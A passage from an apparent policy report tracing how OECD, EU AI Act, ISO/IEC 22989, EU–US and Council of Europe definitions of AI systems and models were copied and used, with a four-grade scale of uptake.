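Its competitors included a set of dimensions for describing tests of generative AI, which Dow and colleagues proposed in 2024, and a repository of risk evaluations, which Weidinger and colleagues built in 2023 and sorted by their own taxonomy of risks. Chouldechova and colleagues also proposed a "shared standard" in 2024 that borrows from measurement in political science. Under their proposal, a tester starts with a loose idea such as "dangerous advice", defines it exactly, turns the definition into a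 procedure for marking answers, and only then applies the procedure. They ask testers to specify the setting and the metric with the same care.

There is some evidence of uptake, but only for part of this work. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has 27 entries in its bibliography, including Chouldechova and colleagues and several other works on whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The Network's advice to define the "measurement construct" before choosing a test is close to that of Chouldechova and colleagues. The bibliography doesn't include the framework by Carro and colleagues, the dimensions or the repository. The Network's members seem to have wanted advice on how to measure more than a scheme for describing measurements. However, one bibliography is thin evidence, and an institute could use a scheme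 without citing it.

### Finding out whether the difference matters

None of this may matter much in practice. Specialists at the institutes talk to each other, and they probably look at a foreign report's methods before its title. If so, the untidy official definitions are harmless to them, and the people at risk of a mistake are those who see only a summary, such as ministers, journalists and companies buying software.

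An inexpensive experiment could show how big that risk is. Researchers could give officials only the summaries of twenty published reports from other governments. The officials would say whether the institute tested a model or a product, whether the safeguards were on, whether there was a requirement to meet, and whether the testers improvised. A second group would get the same summaries plus a one-page description of each test under Carro and colleagues' seven headings. If the first group did about as well as the second, governments could stop worrying about the words. If it did much worse, the next step would be to test whether a common definition of "red-teaming" helps as much as the one-page description. I suspect it wouldn't, because readers couldn't learn from even a perfect definition whether the safeguards were on in a particular test.

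The ISO/IEC project will provide a second test. Its guidance on red-teaming should appear around April 2028 if the committee gets the 36 months that SC 42 has allowed for comparable work. Every country would probably vote for a definition broad enough to cover both the server break-in and the biologists, but the foreign official still wouldn't know which kind of testing a report meant. A definition that required testers to name their target each time would be more useful, and it would be easy to check whether later reports did so.

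## Where the shared definitions were used

People have used the OECD's definition of an AI system far more than the EU–US list, whose best-documented use is in a footnote. The OECD definition helps determine who has duties under European law, and an older version does the same under American law.

### Four grades of use

"Use" can mean anything from a footnote to a redesigned test, so a scale helps. Suppose that several governments publish a shared definition of a harmful answer, and that it includes partial answers. From weakest to strongest, the evidence that somebody used it might be:

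1. A regulator cites the definition in a report.
2. The regulator copies its wording into official guidance.
3. A legislature makes developers report models that give too many harmful answers, and uses the definition to say what counts.
4. Institute B, which used to count only full answers, starts to count partial ones as well, and its failure rate for Model X rises from 8% to 20%.

A high grade doesn't prove that the definition made a difference, because the legislature might have written much the same rule without it. Two texts can also match because both draw on a third. It therefore helps to ask what would probably have happened in each case without the shared text, though the answers are partly guesswork.

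### Two versions of the OECD definition

The OECD's original 2019 definition, quoted in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, described an AI system as a machine that, given "human-defined objectives", could produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its real or virtual surroundings. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and finds that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work. It traces that work to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes AI in terms of agents that perceive their surroundings and act on them.

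The narrower American definition also comes from the OECD, because the US Congress used the older 2019 wording. The federal statute that NTIA quotes in its glossary repeats the OECD's main sentence almost word for word. Some federal reporting obligations and President Trump's order on "super intelligence" rely on this statute.

The OECD explained its changes when it revised the text in 2023. It replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones because a large language model gets some of its objectives from imitating human text and from human feedback. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it considered content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones because contrasting "real" with "virtual" suggests that virtual environments aren't real.

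| Text | Objectives | Outputs named | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Influencing real or virtual environments |
| US federal statute | Human-defined | The same three | Influencing real or virtual environments |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | The same three and content | Can influence physical or virtual environments |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same three and content | Can influence physical or virtual environments |
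| EU–US list, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same three and content | Can influence physical or virtual environments |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same three and content | May influence physical or virtual environments |

The table leaves out autonomy, where EU legislators made their main change. The OECD's 2019 text described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD dropped this phrase in 2023 because readers might think it meant a single system whose autonomy changes over time, and wrote instead that different systems vary in their autonomy. EU legislators used most of the new definition in the AI Act but kept the old phrase.

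The OECD's text mentions autonomy in a separate sentence that describes AI systems but doesn't exclude any. The European Commission, however, reads the EU AI Act as making some autonomy a necessary condition for being an AI system, which rules out systems designed to work only under full manual control.

The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions. The European Commission's *Recital 12* says the Act's definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, to provide legal certainty and international convergence. The OECD hoped that its revision would bring its definition into line with policy processes elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan. If the OECD changed its text partly to suit the EU, some of what the EU later copied from it originally came from the EU.

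The definition clearly reaches the third grade. The Act's bans on certain AI practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and only to systems that meet the definition. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the Act, so a system must usually meet further conditions before any duties apply.

European legislators would have defined AI even without the OECD, because a law on AI systems needs a definition of them. Their 2021 draft already contained one, adapted from the OECD's first definition. The OECD probably kept the EU, the Council of Europe and the experts who wrote the EU–US list from writing three different definitions. This helps anyone who has to read all three documents, but the benefit is smaller than the number of documents that copied the definition suggests.

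### Deep Blue under the same words

Officials who use the same wording don't always apply it to the same systems. OECD's *What is AI?* says the definition covers systems "ranging from simple to complex", and one of its examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, and it found good moves largely by working through possible future positions.

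The Commission's guidelines give examples of systems outside the Act's definition. One is a chess program that scores positions with a formula instead of learning from data, and uses minimax, a method of looking ahead that assumes each player will choose their best move. This is a fair description of Deep Blue, so the Commission probably would not call it an AI system, although the OECD would. The Commission's answer is uncertain because the same guidelines include "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that the Act covers.

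The Commission also excludes programs that do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The OECD had already written that people applying its definition in a particular context might need further criteria to narrow it, and that the definition does not pre-empt regulators' choices.

The extra criteria have not made the boundary very clear. The law firm Matheson wrote in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* that the guidelines do not provide the legal certainty businesses had hoped for. The legislators had given legal certainty as one of their reasons for following international work.

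### The ambiguity that came with the copies

Governments have paid less attention to defining the AI models their institutes test than to defining AI systems. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double-counting. They also found five senses of "AI model" in the OECD's 2024 memorandum alone. In that memorandum, a model can be a component of a system, a representation of something, a function that turns inputs into outputs, a simulation of the system's surroundings, or a policy for choosing actions.

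The memorandum acknowledges that people interpret the word "model" differently, and it deliberately leaves questions of liability to each jurisdiction, which is reasonable for a non-binding text. But EU legislators gave model providers and system providers different duties, so they needed a boundary between models and systems that the OECD had not drawn. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council based its 2024 entry for "model" partly on the OECD's text and combined the first and third of the five senses.

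Copying the definition therefore also spread its ambiguity. Whether a filter counts as part of the model matters to testers, because the filter in the earlier example cut the failure rate from 20% to 3%.

Courts may not need a shared definition to distinguish a model from the system around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible, rather than the underlying model, because it found that the parts of the system around the model had elicited the output. A better definition would have given the judges clearer names for the model and the surrounding system, but they would still have had to find out which one caused the problem.

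### A treaty short of ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that the convention's definition of an AI system is drawn from the OECD's revised text, partly to harmonise terminology, and is not meant to give the term a "universal meaning". As quoted in the legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the definition differs from the OECD's only in saying that outputs "may", rather than "can", influence environments. This change seems unlikely to affect which systems the definition covers.

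The convention is legally binding in form, but it had not taken effect two years after it opened for signature. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (September 2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reported that the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Only the EU had deposited one. The US, the UK, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified. Signatories must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but they don't yet have to carry out its detailed obligations.

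For now this is copied wording, the second grade. Three European parliaments that are more or less willing could help move it to the third. Even then, the drafters left each country considerable freedom in how to implement the convention. They had representatives from dozens of governments and could have written their own definition if the OECD's had not been available. The explanatory report suggests that they valued the OECD's text for its quality as well as for being shared.

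The drafters also took inspiration from the OECD for the stages in an AI system's life, one of which is "testing, verification and validation". The EU–US list, citing a forthcoming OECD text, has "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" at the same point. The absence of "evaluation" seems to make no difference to the convention, because its drafters offer the stages only as examples.

Officials have since taken definitions from documents that had themselves borrowed them. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook, takes its working definitions from the convention, the OECD's memorandum and the Commission's guidelines, among other sources. Where the same sentence appears in all of them, most of it comes from one committee's work in 2023, so the repetition is not evidence of independent agreement.

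### ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard

ISO/IEC 22989 has the most official copies because CEN's approval in 2023 obliged standards bodies in 34 countries to adopt it. The Slovenian edition, for example, is dated 1 November 2023 and is identical to the European one.

These copies are weak evidence that anyone in those countries preferred the standard's definitions, because CEN's rules required national bodies to adopt the text once CEN had approved it. The adoption bound standards bodies, not companies. Its clearest effect was to prevent rival vocabularies, since national bodies had to withdraw any conflicting standard. Without the adoption, some national bodies would probably have used the international text anyway, and others might have kept or written their own.

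European legislators did not use the ISO/IEC definition of an AI system for the AI Act, although it was available more than a year before the OECD revised its own definition. In its guidelines, the European Commission cites the ISO/IEC definition of "inference" as reasoning "by which conclusions are derived from known premises", but says only that its own understanding "does not contradict" this. It reads the Act's phrase "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to include how developers build a system.

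Being a European standard doesn't give the vocabulary any special force under the Act either. Companies are presumed to comply with the Act's requirements only if they follow a *harmonised* standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose. A vocabulary would be an odd candidate because it defines terms and imposes almost no requirements.

ISO/IEC 22989 has more influence through other standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and auditors certify companies against it. It lists ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, meaning that readers need that vocabulary to apply the requirements. If a hospital's contract requires its software supplier to hold the certificate, the supplier's duty depends partly on ISO/IEC's wording. This is a private version of the third grade. Referring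 to a single vocabulary also saves SC 42's members from having to keep definitions consistent across every standard.

The vocabulary has also been used in software. *AI Technology Concepts* (Golpayegani and Pandit, 2026) presents a set of machine-readable terms that organisations can use to record how they use AI. For example, a company could record that a phone uses a neural network (the technique) to recognise faces (the capability) in order to verify its owner's identity (the purpose). Golpayegani and Pandit list ISO/IEC 22989 first among their sources and describe it as an international consensus. A community group at the web standards body W3C published the set, but it is not a W3C standard.

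Yet they print both the ISO/IEC and OECD definitions of an AI system without choosing between them, and they note that no vocabulary is used uniformly in the field. Their other sources include the AI Act and two existing European taxonomies, so they would have had plenty to work with even if ISO/IEC had published nothing. They list the standard's draft amendment on generative AI as a possible future source, which suggests that its slow progress hinders people who build such tools at least somewhat.

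Some American officials combined the two definitions instead. NIST's risk management framework cites both the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989 as sources for its definition of an AI system. NTIA's glossary defines an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system", combining ISO/IEC's "engineered" with the OECD's "machine-based". The glossary takes its definition of "AI" from the federal statute, which refers to human-defined objectives, but its definition of "AI system" does not specify who defines the objectives. Both definitions come largely from the same OECD sentence.

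### One footnote for the EU–US list

The NTIA, an American agency, cited the EU–US list in the glossary it published on 27 March 2024 with a report on AI accountability. The agency defines accountability as the process of holding organisations answerable for the risks and harms of their AI systems. It calls this "closest to" the definition in the list's first edition, under which accountability relates to an allocated responsibility. It says it found that definition useful because OECD guidance separates accountability from responsibility, while the EU–US experts made responsibility part of accountability.

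NTIA wrote its own definition and used the list for comparison, so this citation, though thoughtful, is still the first grade. A footnote adds that NIST's glossary has a "substantially similar" entry, so the agency could have made the same point by citing another American source instead of the list.

At least four of NTIA's ten entries cover terms the list had already defined: accountability, AI model, red-teaming and trustworthy AI. NTIA cited the list only for accountability. For red-teaming it used President Biden's executive order, and for trustworthy AI it quoted NIST and commitments companies had made to the White House. NTIA's stated policy was to use existing US government or other consensus definitions where it could find them. It evidently preferred other texts for red-teaming and trustworthy AI, even though American officials had helped to write the list.

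NTIA published its glossary nine days before ministers announced the list's second edition, so one part of the US government was still using the OECD's old definition of an AI system when another was about to endorse the new one.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, also cited the list, though in a policy argument rather than a test. Its comments to NTIA endorsed the list's definition of accountability, particularly the idea that accountability concerns both how a system performs and how people govern it. Golpayegani and Pandit do not name the list among the sources for their vocabulary.

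A few documents can't show how widely people used the list. An institute might have consulted it when drafting a test plan, or a negotiator might have taken it into a meeting, and neither use would necessarily leave a public record. But one would expect to see the second and third grades in public documents, and the NTIA glossary was a good opportunity for at least the second.

The list's future depended on the Trade and Technology Council. The experts produced the first edition for the council's fourth ministerial meeting, in May 2023, and the second for its sixth, in April 2024. They described the second edition as fulfilling commitments made in the first, but its introduction and account of the method contain no commitment to a third. The council held no further ministerial meeting before the US administration changed in January 2025, and without such meetings the experts have no obvious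 occasion for another edition. Trump's order of September 2026 uses a narrower definition from federal law, so American officials have little reason to ask for one.

### The crosswalks with Singapore and Japan

NIST also compared its risk management framework with those of two Asian partners. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator published a crosswalk between the NIST framework and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. In April 2024, NIST and Japanese officials published a crosswalk comparing terminology in the NIST framework and Japan's AI guidelines for business. A second, broader comparison followed that September.

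NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI and Japan's ten guiding principles both include safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. The Japanese principles also include education, fair competition and innovation, which have no direct match in NIST's list because they are not characteristics of an AI system. Singapore's principles include human oversight and inclusive growth, which NIST does not list either, although its framework discusses human oversight elsewhere.

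Crosswalks are hard to place on the scale because a successful one can leave almost no public evidence that anyone used it. Suppose a company in Singapore has tested a product with AI Verify and wants to show an American customer how its results relate to NIST's framework. An employee can use the crosswalk to look up the matching parts in an afternoon and reuse some of the paperwork. This saves the company money, because otherwise the employee or a consultant would have to make a similar table, and the next company would have to make it again. But the company hasn't cited or copied anything in public.

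### Why tests changed for other reasons

None of the uses described here reaches the fourth grade. This is unsurprising for the OECD's definition, which is meant to establish which systems a text covers. An institute can test a language model for dangerous advice in the same way whether the model's objectives are "human-defined" or "implicit".

"Adaptiveness" is the part of the OECD's definition that comes closest to affecting a test. The OECD points out that if a system keeps learning after release, an earlier assurance of its safety may no longer hold. It suggests building automated tests into the learning process, so that a system certified as fair doesn't become biased later. A speech recogniser that adapts to each user's voice, for example, might need retesting after a few months of use. But in the AI Act's definition a system only "may" be adaptive, and the European Commission confirms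 that adaptiveness doesn't decide whether something is an AI system, so the definition doesn't give testers a reason to repeat a test.

The clearest changes to tests came from the joint exercises. The institutes added an "N.A." category and rewrote the instructions for their automated judges because they had disagreed about particular answers, and they could have made both changes without a shared glossary. A definition that covered how to mark an answer containing a warning followed by dangerous instructions might have had the same effect sooner, but the OECD, ISO/IEC and the EU–US experts had not written one.
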